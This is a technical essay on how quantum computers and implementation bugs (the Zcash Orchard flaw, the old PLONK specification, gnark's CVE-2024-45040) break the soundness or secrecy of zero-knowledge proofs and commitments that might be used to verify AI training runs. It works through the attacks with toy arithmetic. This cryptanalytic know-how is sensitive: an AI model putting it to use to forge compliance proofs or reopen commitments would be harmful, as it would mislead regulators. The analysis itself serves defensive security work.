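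A larger setup ceremony doesn't protect against a CRQC. Each participant in a ceremony multiplies their own random numbers into the secrets, and against ordinary computers the result is safe if at least one participant destroys their numbers. A CRQC computes the final secrets directly from the published points, however many participants were honest.

Babbush and colleagues call this an on-setup attack. The quantum computer runs once and outputs a number of about 32 bytes, which the attacker can use, copy or sell. Anyone who has the number can forge proofs on an ordinary computer. In the training example, an intelligence agency with a CRQC could give the number to a developer in its own country, who could then forge proofs of compliance with any rule the regulator had written for that reference string. The regulator could run a new setup, but the agency could solve that one as well.

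Curve-based systems without a trapdoor, such as Halo 2 and Bulletproofs, are also vulnerable. Their commitments are built from a list of public points and are binding only while nobody knows the logarithms between those points. An attacker who computes these logarithms can open a commitment to different data, as the sender in the toy group could by knowing that h = g^3.

### Why nobody can spot a forgery

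The regulator can't protect itself by inspecting the proofs more closely. Groth16 is perfectly zero-knowledge, so no test can tell a real proof of a true statement from a simulated one. The definition Groth uses requires this even when the test has the trapdoor, so a regulator with its own CRQC couldn't tell them apart either.

The toy example shows why forged and honest Groth16 proofs have the same distribution. An honest prover adds a fresh random multiple of δ to a and another to b, so each of the 101 · 101 = 10,201 possible pairs is equally likely. The equation then allows exactly one c for each pair. The forger picks a and b at random and solves for that c, so each of the same 10,201 proofs is again equally likely. PLONK proofs also contain random blinding, but their honest and forged distributions can differ by a negligible amount.

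This argument compares proofs of the same true statement. A false statement has no honest proofs to compare with, but its accepted proofs also consist of one c for every pair of a and b. A test that rejected forged proofs of false statements and passed honest proofs of true ones would be a test of whether the statement is true, so a regulator who had one wouldn't need the proof.

A forger who copies g^α and h^β, as the hackers in the Veil and Foom cases did, can be detected because the first two elements of the proof match the public parameters. But Groth16 proofs are re-randomizable, which the cryptography blogger alinush lists as a privacy advantage. Anyone can turn a valid proof into a fresh-looking one for the same statement, using only public points. The forgery with exponents 5, 6 and 88 can become 53, 18 and 93, which also passes, since 53 · 18 = 954 and 30 + 140 + 3 · 93 = 449 are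 both 45 modulo 101.

The only remaining check is whether the claim itself is plausible. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* describes how an attack on Google's proof program produced a proof that a circuit for adding points on an elliptic curve used no Toffoli gates. The firm calls this proof cryptographically indistinguishable from one of a real improvement. An expert would have been suspicious, because such a circuit needs Toffoli gates or something equivalent. But a developer forging a claim about training would choose a believable number, such as 8 · 10^25 operations.

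### A flaw that nobody can rule out having been used

In 2026, a bug caused a similar problem for users of the cryptocurrency Zcash, with no quantum computer involved. Zcash's private pools hide the sender, recipient and amount of each payment, and the network relies on proofs that nobody has created money from nothing. On May 29, the security engineer Taylor Hornby found that the proofs for one pool, Orchard, didn't guarantee this.

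*The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) explains that the program behind the proofs lacked a constraint on an elliptic-curve multiplication, so a user could enter false values and still pass the check. Hornby wrote an exploit with the help of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model and ran it in a local test environment, where it created unlimited counterfeit coins. The flaw had existed since Orchard opened in May 2022, and Zcash's developers fixed it within days of its discovery.

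Nobody can establish cryptographically whether someone used the flaw in those four years, because the proof for a counterfeit coin would have passed the same check as an honest one. The pool was designed to hide the amounts that would reveal the difference.

Wilcox and colleagues think earlier use of the flaw is unlikely. Expert reviewers had missed it for years, Hornby found it in a deliberate search with tools that few others had, and an attacker had only a few days to act after the discovery. These arguments are reasonable, but they are about who was likely to have found the bug, and Wilcox and colleagues say that users shouldn't have to rely on their assessment. Many holders evidently didn't rely on it, as Ivezic reports that the price of the currency fell from about $624 to about $309 between June 4 and June 5, partly because a prominent investor sold his whole position.

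Zcash has a way to limit the damage. In July it opened a new pool, Ironwood, and Zcash enforces a rule that no more coins can leave a pool than verifiably entered it. The rule would stop any counterfeit coins from increasing the total, but it wouldn't identify them. A forum user replying to Wilcox and colleagues pointed out that a fast attacker could move counterfeit coins out before the real owners moved theirs.

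A big enough fraud involving coins eventually shows because the total must add up. Babbush and colleagues describe this for Tornado Cash, a payment-mixing service that uses proofs based on elliptic curves, where a quantum attacker could withdraw other people's deposits unnoticed until the balance reached zero. A regulator of AI training would have no such balance to check. If a developer falsely claimed to have trained within 10^26 operations, the regulator would need evidence from outside the proof to detect it.

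The comparison is limited because Orchard's proof system worked correctly, and the developers could repair the program it was applied to. After a quantum attack on the curve, repairing the program would not help, because the verifier would accept forged proofs for any program.

### How large a quantum computer the attack needs

Babbush and colleagues designed two circuits for secp256k1, Bitcoin's curve. The first uses 1,200 logical (error-corrected) qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the second uses 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. They assume that the control system takes 10 microseconds to react to a measurement and that a 50% overhead brings the time per gate to 15 microseconds. The circuits would then take about 23 and 18 minutes, respectively.

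Their estimate of fewer than 500,000 physical qubits covers both circuits and assumes a superconducting chip where each qubit connects to four neighbors and about one operation in a thousand fails. They compare it with an earlier estimate of about 9 million physical qubits for a photonic machine.

Preparing half of the calculation in advance would cut the time to 9 or 12 minutes. That matters for stealing a Bitcoin payment before the network confirms it, but a reference string is public for years, so an attacker doesn't need the speedup. Babbush and colleagues say that operations on neutral-atom and ion-trap machines are 100 to 1,000 times slower. Even at 1,000 times slower, an 18-minute calculation would take less than two weeks, so a machine too slow to steal a payment before confirmation could still break a reference string.

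Google kept its circuits secret, but two months later André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published circuits of similar cost, using ideas from the Google team's earlier papers (Gidney 2026, *The French have the Quantum Circuits*). Gidney, one of the Google authors, congratulated him on a slightly lower gate count. Schrottenloher's preprint, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), gives the best previous result as around 200 million Toffoli gates and about twice as many qubits.

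A newer design by Häner and colleagues, which Guang and colleagues take as their baseline, reduces the requirements further, to about 1,450 logical qubits and 39 million gates. Each attempt has an estimated 86% chance of success, so three attempts give a more than 99% chance of at least one success.

| Design for secp256k1 | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer qubits | 1,200 | 90 million |
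| Babbush and colleagues, fewer gates | 1,450 | 70 million |
| Häner and colleagues | 1,457 | 39 million per attempt |
| Guang and colleagues | 1,246 | 11.9 million in each of 102 runs |

Guang and colleagues' design uses about 1.2 billion gates in total, about ten times as many as three attempts with the baseline. They accept the extra gates in exchange for smaller runs, because every logical qubit can fail at every step and a single error can spoil a run. The baseline run has about 57 billion opportunities for an error (qubits times gates), so its error rate has to be well below one in 57 billion. Their longest run has about 15 billion opportunities. They also prove that a run that is too short yields almost no information about the secret, which limits how far the attack can be split. Under their limit on total work, splitting alone would shrink the largest run by a factor of at most 1.86,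 and the rest of the reduction comes from more efficient arithmetic.

Reducing only the number of qubits can greatly increase the gate count. Babbush and colleagues cite a design that uses only 1,100 logical qubits but needs more than 100 billion Toffoli gates. Ivezic mentions a July 2026 preprint whose design uses 835 logical qubits, also with a much higher gate count than Google's. Gidney thinks a CRQC within years is possible but less likely than not.

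None of the estimates is for BN254 or BLS12-381, the curves that Groth16 and KZG commonly use. Babbush and colleagues expect an attack on BN254 to need moderately more resources than one on secp256k1. Part of the difference probably comes from secp256k1's prime, which is very close to a power of two and makes arithmetic on that curve simpler. BLS12-381 has 381-bit coordinates, so some of the quantum registers would have to be about 50% larger. Ivezic calls the figures for both curves extrapolations and notes that the Google-led paper had not been peer-reviewed.

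Babbush and colleagues' circuits need about 4.5 logical qubits for each bit of the curve's prime, so by a crude scaling BLS12-381 would need about 1,700. That curve's group has only about 2^255 elements, so the number of point additions would stay about the same, but each would multiply numbers 1.5 times as long, which takes a little over twice as many gates. The 90 million gates would become about 200 million, which would take about 50 minutes at 15 microseconds each. An optimized circuit could need fewer gates, and a real machine could be slower. But a reference string stays in use for years, so the attack would be practical even if it took a hundred times as long as this estimate.

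## Why proofs already made keep their secrets, and when they do not

Suppose someone copies the developer's proof in 2027 and keeps the file until a CRQC exists. The regulator would then have to stop accepting new proofs. The developer would worry about whether the old file now reveals the weights or the training data.

A quantum computer cannot extract the developer's secrets from a correctly made Groth16 proof, because Groth16's secrecy does not depend on the elliptic curve. Even if the developer published the trapdoor, and the exponents a, b and c instead of the curve points, readers would learn only that the statement is true. PLONK has had almost the same guarantee only since June 2022, when a change to its specification closed a leak.

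### Every valid witness fits a Groth16 proof

An honest Groth16 prover computes the first two exponents as

a = α + A + rδ

b = β + B + sδ

The prover calculates the sums A and B from the witness and picks new random numbers r and s for each proof. The verifier's equation then determines c.

The forged proof in the Groth16 example had the exponents 11, 13 and 92, with α = 5, β = 6, δ = 3 and arithmetic modulo 101. An honest prover could have sent the same proof. Suppose an attacker has solved every logarithm and wants to tell which of two valid witnesses produced it. If the witness has A = 2, then a = 11 requires 5 + 2 + 3r = 11, so 3r = 4 and r = 35, because 3 · 35 = 105, which is 4 modulo 101. If the witness has A = 9, then 3r = −3, so r = −1, which is 100 modulo 101. The same calculation for b = 13 gives s for each witness.

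| | A | r | B | s | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One witness | 2 | 35 | 4 | 1 | 11, 13, 92 |
| Another witness | 9 | 100 | 1 | 2 | 11, 13, 92 |

Since δ isn't zero, the attacker finds exactly one pair (r, s) for every valid witness. An honest prover picks each pair with a probability of 1 in 10,201, so every valid witness was equally likely to produce this proof. An attacker who gave the first witness a 70% chance before seeing the proof should still give it 70% afterwards. More computing power can't help, because the proof contains nothing that favors one pair over another.

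The definition of zero-knowledge in Groth's 2016 paper sets no limit on the attacker's computing power, so it covers attackers with a CRQC. The proof is a fixed file of ordinary bits, so an attacker with a quantum computer gets the same information from it as one with a laptop.

### How PLONK hides its polynomials

A PLONK proof contains commitments to the prover's polynomials and some of their values in the clear. Mina Protocol's *A More Efficient Approach to Zero Knowledge for PLONK* explains that these values must not reveal anything about the witness.

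Suppose a program has two steps, and in each the prover must know a square root of 4 modulo 101. The roots are 2 and −2, so there are four possible witnesses. The prover encodes its two secret numbers in a polynomial f, where f(1) is the number for one step and f(−1) is the number for the other. If both numbers are 2, the simplest choice is f(X) = 2. If they are 2 and −2, it is f(X) = 2X. As in the earlier PLONK example, the trapdoor τ is 10 and the hash function outputs the random point 3, so the proof contains the commitment g^(f(10)) and the value f(3). With these polynomials, f(3) would be 2 for the first witness and 6 for the second, so anyone could tell which of the two the prover used.

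The prover therefore adds a random multiple of X² − 1:

f(X) = 2 + (b₁X + b₂)(X² − 1)

X² − 1 is zero at 1 and −1, so adding a multiple of it changes the values elsewhere but keeps the secret numbers the same, and the program's equations still hold. With b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 3, the prover gets f(10) = 77 and f(3) = 50. A prover whose secret numbers are 2 and −2 would start from 2X instead, and would get the same 77 and 50 with b₁ = 24 and b₂ = 85. The attacker sees two values and the prover used two random numbers, so for each witness, exactly one choice of b₁ and b₂ again gives the values the attacker sees.

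*Exploiting Vulnerable Implementations of ZK-based Cryptographic Schemes Used in the Ethereum Ecosystem* (Ciobotaru, Peter and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that the degree of the blinding polynomial must be at least the number of points at which the prover opens the commitment. The prover in the example opens f at one point, so b₁X + b₂, which has degree 1, is enough. The extra coefficient hides the commitment itself. Some implementations get the same effect by adding a few steps to the program and filling them with random numbers.

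PLONK's secrecy is statistical and not perfect because a random number used in the proof can happen to reveal a secret. If the hash function had output 1 instead of 3, the proof would have contained f(1), one of the two secret numbers. This has a 2% chance of happening in the toy field. In a real system, the difference between honest and simulated proofs is at most (5n + 2)/p, where n is the number of steps in the program, rounded up to a power of two, and p is the size of the curve's group. For n = 2^25 (about 33 million steps) and a 254-bit curve, this bound is about 2^−226. For a training run split into a billion such proofs, the total is at most about 2^−196.

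### The case against harvesting proofs

"Harvest now, decrypt later" attacks work well against ordinary encryption. Two computers that set up a secure connection using an elliptic curve send each other g^x and g^y, and both derive the key from g^(xy). Someone who records the traffic can use a CRQC years later to find x, compute the key and read the messages. Only one key fits the recording, so the attacker knows when they have found it.

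Justin Thaler argues in a16z crypto's *Quantum computing and blockchains* that zero-knowledge SNARKs, even those that use elliptic curves, aren't exposed to attackers who store data now to decrypt later with a quantum computer. He thinks governments are surely archiving encrypted traffic already, so anyone who needs confidentiality for 10 to 50 years should switch to post-quantum encryption now. He considers proofs less urgent because zero-knowledge holds even against a quantum attacker, so a stored proof contains nothing to decrypt. He makes an exception for blockchains that also publish encrypted or otherwise hidden payment details, which can leak independently of any proof.

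The argument is right about Groth16 and about PLONK as its specification stands today, but it has several premises that can fail in practice:

- The specification blinds everything that depends on the witness.
- The developer's software follows the specification.
- The random numbers are unpredictable, and the software never reuses them.
- The reference string has the correct form.

An outsider can't check the first three by looking at the proof. A Groth16 proof made with r and s set to zero still passes verification, as does a PLONK proof made without the blinding polynomials. The regulator can switch to another proof system when the old one loses its soundness, but the developer can't repair a leak, because it can't recall copies of a proof it sent out years ago.

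### The leak in PLONK's original specification

The premise about the specification failed for PLONK. Gabizon, Zachary Williamson and Oana Ciobotaru published the system in 2019 with only an informal argument that it was zero-knowledge. Marek Sefranek later tried to prove it and found that the prover used too few random numbers. The specification changed in June 2022, and in *How (Not) to Simulate PLONK* (2024) he proved that the corrected version is statistically zero-knowledge and described an attack on the old one.

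The mistake concerned the quotient polynomial t. In the square-root program,

t(X) = (f(X)² − 4) / (X² − 1)

and the prover commits to t to show that the division leaves no remainder. In real PLONK, t is about three times as long as the witness polynomials. The prover cuts it into three pieces and commits to each, because committing to t as a whole would need a reference string about three times as long. Two pieces are enough for the toy program, so t(X) = t₁(X) + X² · t₂(X). With both secret numbers equal to 2 and the blinding numbers 1 and 3,

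t(X) = X⁴ + 6X³ + 8X² − 2X + 3

The pieces are t₁(X) = −2X + 3 and t₂(X) = X² + 6X + 8. Their values at τ = 10 are 84 and 67, so the proof contains g^84 and g^67.

The value of the whole polynomial gives nothing away, because t(10) is (77² − 4)/(10² − 1) = 17 for every witness that fits f(10) = 77. But the way 17 splits between the two pieces depends on the witness. This gives an attacker who can solve logarithms a test:

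1. Compute the logarithms in the reference string and the proof, which gives τ = 10, f(10) = 77 and the pieces 84 and 67.
2. Choose a candidate witness and work out the only blinding numbers that fit f(10) = 77 and f(3) = 50.
3. Calculate what the two pieces would have been and compare them with the real ones.

If the witness is two 2s, the blinding numbers are 1 and 3, the pieces are 84 and 67, and the candidate passes. If the witness is 2 and −2, the blinding numbers are 24 and 85, and the candidate fails because the pieces would have to be 21 and 4. The other two of the four candidates also fail, so the attacker learns that the prover used two 2s.

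Real PLONK has more polynomials and more random numbers, but Sefranek's attack on it has the same structure. His attacker has unlimited computing power, recovers the blinding values and can tell which of two candidate witnesses the prover used. A CRQC would be enough in practice, because computing the logarithms is the only step that an ordinary computer can't do. The attacker needs τ, which is the same for every proof that uses the reference string, and the logarithms of seven commitments in each proof. The crude estimate for the larger of the two common curves is 50 minutes per logarithm, so all eight would take less than seven hours.

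With the correction, the prover in the toy program picks a random number ρ, adds ρX² to t₁ and subtracts ρ from t₂. The two changes cancel when the verifier combines the pieces, so the verifier doesn't change and the proof doesn't get longer. With ρ = 6, the pieces become 78 and 61. The witness 2 and −2 now fits these values too, with ρ = 44, because 21 + 44 · 100 ≡ 78 and 4 − 44 ≡ 61 modulo 101. Real PLONK has three pieces and needs two such random numbers.

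The old version's leak shows that a proof system can be secure against today's computers and still be a target for harvesting. Sefranek's attack requires computing discrete logarithms. Once a CRQC exists, the attack will work on every stored proof made to the old specification, and the 2022 correction does not protect those proofs.

### Testing a guess and reading out the weights

Sefranek's attack confirms a guess about the witness but doesn't recover one the attacker has no idea about, which makes a large difference for a training run.

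A 480-byte PLONK proof contains 3,840 bits, while a model with a billion 8-bit weights contains 8 billion bits. An attacker would therefore need at least two million proofs about the same model to recover all its weights, even if every bit of every proof revealed one bit of them.

Testing a guess also takes a lot of computation when the statement covers a whole training run. The attacker needs a complete candidate witness, including every intermediate value, so someone who suspects that the developer trained on a particular dataset would have to rerun the training on it. If the commitments in the statement use a hash function with a 256-bit random number, the attacker would also have to guess that number, which is part of the witness. Computing discrete logarithms doesn't help with that, and Grover's search is far too slow.

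The risk is greater when the secret part is small and the attacker knows the rest. Suppose a competitor has stolen a developer's weights and wants to know which of ten public test sets the developer used in a proof about the model's score. If nothing else in the witness is secret, the competitor can find the right one by running the test on each of the ten candidates. If the secret is a single yes-or-no answer, a proof that allows even one test reveals it.

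A developer who publishes many proofs also gives an attacker more data to analyze. Some designs prove a training run in small pieces, perhaps one for each step. If the developer publishes every piece instead of one final proof that covers them all, a mistake in the blinding leaks a little information with each piece.

### When the software or the random numbers fail

Software written from a specification can keep a flaw after the specification is corrected. The 2025 talk, from the security firm OpenZeppelin and the company Pi Squared, came almost three years after the change. Its presenters, who include Ciobotaru, one of PLONK's three designers, reported that they had come across an implementation, not named in their slides, that left out the blinding of the quotient pieces. Their point is that blinding each witness polynomial isn't always enough, because a design may contain other polynomials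 that also need it.

Forgetting a random number is an easy error to overlook because the proofs still pass every test. Only someone who compares the code with the specification or tries to attack the proofs will notice. A missing constraint is easier to find, because a programmer can write a false proof and watch the verifier accept it.

Bad random numbers cause a similar problem for Groth16, even though its specification is sound. Suppose the developer's software uses r = 35 in two proofs, one made before a small change to the model and one after, and that A changes from 2 to 9. The first exponent is 11 in the earlier proof and 5 + 9 + 105 = 119, or 18 modulo 101, in the later one. Subtracting 11 from 18 removes α and the blinding and leaves 7, the change in A. An attacker with an ordinary computer can do the subtraction on the curve points to get g^7 and check guesses about the change against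 it. An attacker with a CRQC can compute the 7 directly.

Predictable random numbers are also dangerous. If the software derives r from a 32-bit seed, r has only about four billion possible values. An attacker can make a table of g^(rδ) for all of them, remove α and a guessed A from the first element of the proof, and look up what remains. If it appears in the table, the guess is almost certainly right. The attacker doesn't need a quantum computer and can do this years later, when someone discovers the weakness in the random number generator.

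The developer can guard against all of these failures because it runs the prover. It can choose the software, have someone audit the blinding, and destroy the random numbers after use. The regulator has no such control over soundness, which has to hold even if the developer writes its own prover.

### When the setup is dishonest

Groth's definition of zero-knowledge gives the attacker the trapdoor but assumes that an honest party generated the reference string. In the training example, the regulator might insist on running the setup itself, since anyone else who kept the trapdoor could forge proofs. The developer then needs to know whether a malicious regulator could build a reference string that makes proofs leak secret information.

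The regulator could learn a secret weight by tampering with the string if the developer didn't check it. To compute c, a Groth16 prover raises certain points in the string to the power of the numbers in its witness and combines the results. Suppose the regulator secretly adds 1 to the exponent of the point for one weight, which is 75 after scaling. With a = 11, b = 13 and v = 20, c should be 92, but the developer's software produces 92 + 75 = 167, or 66 modulo 101. The regulator knows the trapdoor, so it can compute g^92. Dividing the g^66 it received by g^92 gives g^75, and if the weights have only a few hundred possible values, it can find the 75 by trying them all. Unlike Sefranek's test, this attack reveals a secret value directly.

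The proof in this example fails verification, so the developer would notice the problem by checking its own proof before sending it. This check isn't a complete defense, because the regulator could tamper with a point whose witness number is usually zero, such as a marker that equals 1 only if a certain file was in the training data. The proof would then fail only if the marker was 1, so a developer who refused to send a failed proof would reveal that the file was in the training data.

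The better defense is to check the reference string once, before using it. Anyone can use pairings to test that its points are consistent, for example that the same τ connects g^τ to g^(τ²), and can see whether g^δ is the identity element, which would mean that δ is zero. If the string has the correct form, every valid witness fits a Groth16 proof in exactly one way, whatever numbers the regulator chose and even if it kept them. Cryptographers call secrecy that survives a dishonest setup subversion zero-knowledge.

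A prover also needs to check PLONK's string to make sure that g^(τⁿ) differs from g. The blinding polynomial is a multiple of Xⁿ − 1, which is zero at n points. If a malicious setup chose one of these points as τ, the commitments would have no blinding. In the square-root program, for example, τ = 1 would make the commitment to f equal to g^(f(1)), where f(1) is a secret number.

The regulator therefore has to trust that nobody kept the setup's trapdoor, which it can't check by looking at the string, while the developer only needs the string to have the correct form.

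### Google's proof about a secret circuit

Babbush and colleagues' proof about their secret circuit is the best-known example of a proof that outsiders have tried to break. The circuit adds two points on Bitcoin's curve, the part of Shor's algorithm that takes the most computation. They claim publicly that the version with fewer qubits uses at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million non-Clifford gates (essentially Toffoli gates). The program that tests the circuit derives its 9,024 inputs from a hash of the circuit, so the team couldn't pick easy ones. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would pass all the tests with probability at most 0.99^9,024, or about 2^−130.

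The team ran the test program in SP1, a system that proves ordinary software ran correctly. SP1 divides the computation into shards of about four million instructions, makes a STARK for each shard and compresses these into a single STARK. SP1's STARKs don't hide their witness, so the team used the single STARK as the input to one more proof, made with Groth16. The Groth16 proof shows that the prover knows a valid STARK, without revealing the STARK or the circuit behind it.

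The Groth16 wrapper uses a pairing-friendly elliptic curve, so a large enough quantum computer could forge it, as Babbush and colleagues acknowledge. But that computer could not recover the real circuit from the published proof, provided that the software blinded the wrapper correctly and nobody publishes the STARKs inside it. The circuit's public SHA-256 hash only lets someone who already has an identical file recognize it.

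Soundness failed while zero-knowledge held, without a quantum computer, when Trail of Bits forged a proof of better figures than Google's. The firm still couldn't find out what Google's circuit does and called the question unanswerable. It could only infer from earlier research which obstacles the circuit must have overcome. For instance, a standard method for dividing numbers on a quantum computer needs 512 extra qubits to keep the calculation reversible, and Google's qubit count is too low to include them.

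The secret lasted only until Schrottenloher published similar circuits, which he designed without using the proof. Gidney writes that his team didn't expect the secret to last the year, because they had already published the main idea, a way of multiplying numbers with fewer qubits, in a paper on a different algorithm. He now thinks they should have published openly. He argues that announcing a secret solution draws people to the problem, and that knowing a solution exists helps them a great deal.

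An AI developer should expect the same, because the statement being proved is public. If the developer proved that a model reached a certain test score with only 10^25 operations, every competitor would learn that such a training run is possible.

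## Commitments and encrypted files that accompany a proof

Zero-knowledge guarantees only that a proof reveals nothing beyond its statement. The statement includes the commitments to the weights and the data, as well as any encrypted file whose contents the developer proves something about. These items can therefore leak information even if the developer blinds the proof perfectly.

In the 2027 example, the developer might send the regulator the proof, the two commitments, the result of the check and an encrypted set of training logs. Each item's vulnerability to a CRQC depends on how the developer made it.

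| Item | Can a CRQC uncover the secret? | Can someone with a CRQC swap the contents? |
|---|---|---|
| Bare power, g^w | Yes, it reads w directly | No |
| Plain KZG commitment | It reads one number, which can confirm a guess or give away a short secret | Yes |
| Pedersen commitment, g^w · h^r with a random r, or a blinded KZG commitment | No | Yes |
| Hash of the file alone | Only by guessing the file, as today | No known practical way |
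| Salted hash (of the file and a random number) | No known practical way | No known practical way |
| Pedersen commitment in which r is a hash of w and a secret seed | No known practical way | No, if a later proof checks the hash |
| File encrypted with elliptic-curve key exchange | Yes, all of it | Not a commitment |
| File encrypted with hybrid key exchange | No, unless the post-quantum half also fails | Not a commitment |
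| Public outputs, such as a test score | They contain no secret | They are only as reliable as the proof |

### Reopening a Pedersen commitment

*Constant-Size Commitments to Polynomials and Their Applications* (Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg) compares two ways of committing to a number w with a group such as an elliptic curve. The first is to publish g^w, which binds absolutely because only one number in the field gives that point, but anyone who can compute discrete logarithms can find w. The second is the Pedersen commitment, g^w · h^r, which we used in the earlier example with a group of 11 elements. It hides w absolutely but binds only while nobody knows the exponent that relates h to g.

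Let h = g^17, with exponents taken modulo 101. If the developer commits to 8 with the blinding number 3, the published point is g^59, since 8 + 17 · 3 = 59. A CRQC can find 17 and 59, but these don't reveal the 8, because committing to 0 with the blinding number 51, or to 75 with the blinding number 5, gives the same point.

A developer who knows that h = g^17 can claim that it committed to 20. It needs a number r for which 20 + 17r = 59 modulo 101, so 17r = 39. Since 17 · 6 = 102, which is 1 modulo 101, multiplying both sides by 6 gives r = 234, or 32 modulo 101. The regulator computes g^20 · h^32, whose exponent is 20 + 17 · 32 = 564, or 59 modulo 101, so it accepts.

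A Pedersen commitment to a whole model uses a separate public point for each weight, but swapping the model takes only one discrete logarithm. The developer computes the unblinded point for the old weights and for the new ones, divides the first by the second, and finds the exponent that takes h to the result. Adding this exponent to the old r gives the new r.

Suppose that in 2035 the regulator suspects the 2027 model was trained on the banned files and orders the developer to open its commitment. A developer with a CRQC can hand over a harmless model and a blinding number that makes it match the commitment. The regulator can then no longer tell which weights the developer registered, although the commitment still reveals nothing about them.

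An outsider could do the same. In the toy example, a rival who reads the 17 and the 59 can work out that 20 fits with 32 without knowing the 8 or the 3. The rival could then publish a matching "opening" of the commitment to a model trained on the banned files. Once a CRQC exists, an opening is therefore no evidence for or against the developer.

Some audits also need a commitment to stay binding over time. In Liang and colleagues' system, the auditor reveals its test sequences only after the developer has committed to the weights, so the developer can't tune the model to the test. If the binding depends on discrete logarithms, a developer with a CRQC could wait for the sequences, tune a copy of the model on them and open the earlier commitment to the tuned weights.

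### Guessing the contents of an unblinded commitment

A plain KZG commitment is deterministic, so anyone who has a candidate checkpoint and the reference string needs no quantum computer to compute the candidate's commitment and compare it with the registered one. The candidate could be a stolen file or an open-weight model that the developer claims to have trained itself. A regulator might welcome this check, since it could match a leaked checkpoint to its registration. But identical commitments also reveal when a developer has registered the same model twice.

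Kate and colleagues prove that plain KZG is hiding if discrete logarithms are hard. Their definition of hiding assumes a random polynomial and an attacker who has to compute one of its unrevealed values. Model weights aren't random, and an attacker who can confirm a guess about them has already learned something.

An attacker with a CRQC can compute the exponent in a commitment. Suppose the developer commits to two weights between 0 and 9 as the polynomial 4X + 2, with the trapdoor τ = 10 as before. An ordinary attacker sees g^42 and has to test up to 100 pairs of weights. A quantum attacker can compute both 42 and τ, then read the weights 4 and 2 off as the digits of 42.

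This stops working once there are more weights than the number can hold. With a third weight as the coefficient of X², ten sets of weights give 42, including 2, 4 and 0, and also 1, 5 and 9, because 1 + 50 + 900 = 951, which is 42 modulo 101. The attacker can't tell which of the ten is right, even with unlimited computing power.

A model with a billion 8-bit weights contains 8 billion bits, while the exponent of a KZG commitment has about 254 bits. On average, about 2^7,999,999,746 different weight files share each commitment, so no computer can recover the model from the commitment alone. But 254 bits are enough to confirm a guess. If an attacker has a million candidate checkpoints and one matches the commitment, it is almost certainly the registered model.

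Opening the polynomial at more points gives the attacker more of its values. Kate and colleagues show that if fewer values are revealed than the polynomial's degree, the rest stay hidden even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. For a random polynomial with a billion coefficients, the attacker would need about a billion values. Rounded weights contain less information, so about 31 million values could determine them in principle, but nobody knows a practical way to solve for a billion small unknowns from so few equations.

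Short secrets are at greater risk. Suppose the developer commits separately to the proportions in which it mixed 20 data sources, with each proportion rounded to 8 bits. The secret has 160 bits, and an ordinary attacker who splits the search into two halves still needs about 2^80 steps. A quantum attacker can compute the commitment's exponent, which gives one equation in 20 small unknowns. An ordinary computer can then solve that equation with lattice methods.

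*Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024), a paper on auditing private machine learning, notes that if someone keeps the KZG trapdoor τ, the commitment is no longer binding but is still hiding. This is true while discrete logarithms are hard, because someone who knows τ still can't get 42 from g^42. A CRQC can compute both the trapdoor and the exponent, so it affects both columns of the table for plain KZG.

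Fixing this takes little extra computation. Kate and colleagues describe a version that adds a second, random polynomial and hides the first even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. They also note that making a single committed value random is enough to stop such an attacker from telling two commitments apart. In the toy example, if the coefficient of X² is a random number from 0 to 100 instead of a weight, each of the 100 possible pairs fits 42 with exactly one value of that coefficient. The developer needs more random numbers if it also opens the polynomial at some points, as PLONK does.

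### The missing random number in gnark

In 2024 the security firm Zellic reported that gnark, a widely used library for writing proofs, attached unblinded commitments to some of its Groth16 proofs. The Groth16 proof itself was blinded correctly, but an extension that the library's designers had added for speed caused the leak.

The extension lets a program check many equations at once by combining them with a random number. The prover must not choose this number, so gnark commits to some of the secret values and derives the number from a hash of the commitment. The commitment is sent with the proof. Programmers could create commitments without asking for them, because gnark's standard range checks, which confirm that a value fits in a certain number of bits, can use commitments internally. A proof about training needs many range checks, since each rounding step in fixed-point arithmetic must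 stay within bounds.

Zellic's example is a proof that the public number 30 is a product of two secret factors, 3 and 10. Suppose, in a simplified version, that the prover commits to the factors with the public points g^5 and g^7. The commitment then has the exponent 3 · 5 + 10 · 7 = 85. There are only six possible pairs:

| Secret factors | Exponent modulo 101 |
|---|---|
| 2 and 15 | 14 |
| 3 and 10 | 85 |
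| 5 and 6 | 67 |
| 6 and 5 | 65 |
| 10 and 3 | 71 |
| 15 and 2 | 89 |

An attacker computes the six points and sees which one matches. The advisory reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2024-45040* (2024) says this breaks Groth16's perfect zero-knowledge, and notes that gnark's sample code committed to variables named "Secrets".

*CVE-2024-45040 Detail*, from the US standards agency NIST, says that an attacker may be able to enumerate small values, but that the search becomes infeasible if there are many committed values or many possibilities for each. This is reassuring for a developer whose commitment covers millions of unknown weights, but less so for one whose weights have leaked and who wants to hide the only remaining secret, such as which test set it used. An attacker with a CRQC could also find a short secret by solving an equation instead of searching, as with the 20 data sources.

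Version 0.11.0 fixed the flaw by adding a random value to the list of committed values. If the random value has its own public point, it works like the r in a Pedersen commitment, so proofs made with the corrected version hide the committed values even from a CRQC. Anyone with a copy of a proof made with an earlier version can still test guesses about the committed values.

Zellic found a second flaw, which affected soundness, in the same extension. When a program used two or more commitments, a cheating prover could move values from one to another and so choose in advance a number that was supposed to be random. Upgrading the verifiers fixed the flaw.

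### Hashes

Anyone with a candidate file can check whether it matches an unsalted hash of the weights. Adding a 256-bit random salt prevents this, even if the attacker has a CRQC.

To break the binding of a hash commitment, a developer has to find two files with the same hash. For SHA-256, this takes about 2^128 steps on an ordinary computer. The best known quantum method would in theory take about 2^85 steps, but it also needs a quantum-accessible memory of about that size, which nobody expects to build.

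Binding usually means that nobody can find two openings of the same commitment, but this definition is too weak against quantum attackers. *Quantum Attacks on Classical Proof Systems* (2014) describes an artificial commitment that meets the definition, yet a quantum attacker can open it to any message. The attacker publishes a commitment without choosing a message and keeps a quantum state that covers many possible openings. When it later picks a message, it searches the state for an opening that fits. The search uses up the state, so the attacker never has two openings at once.

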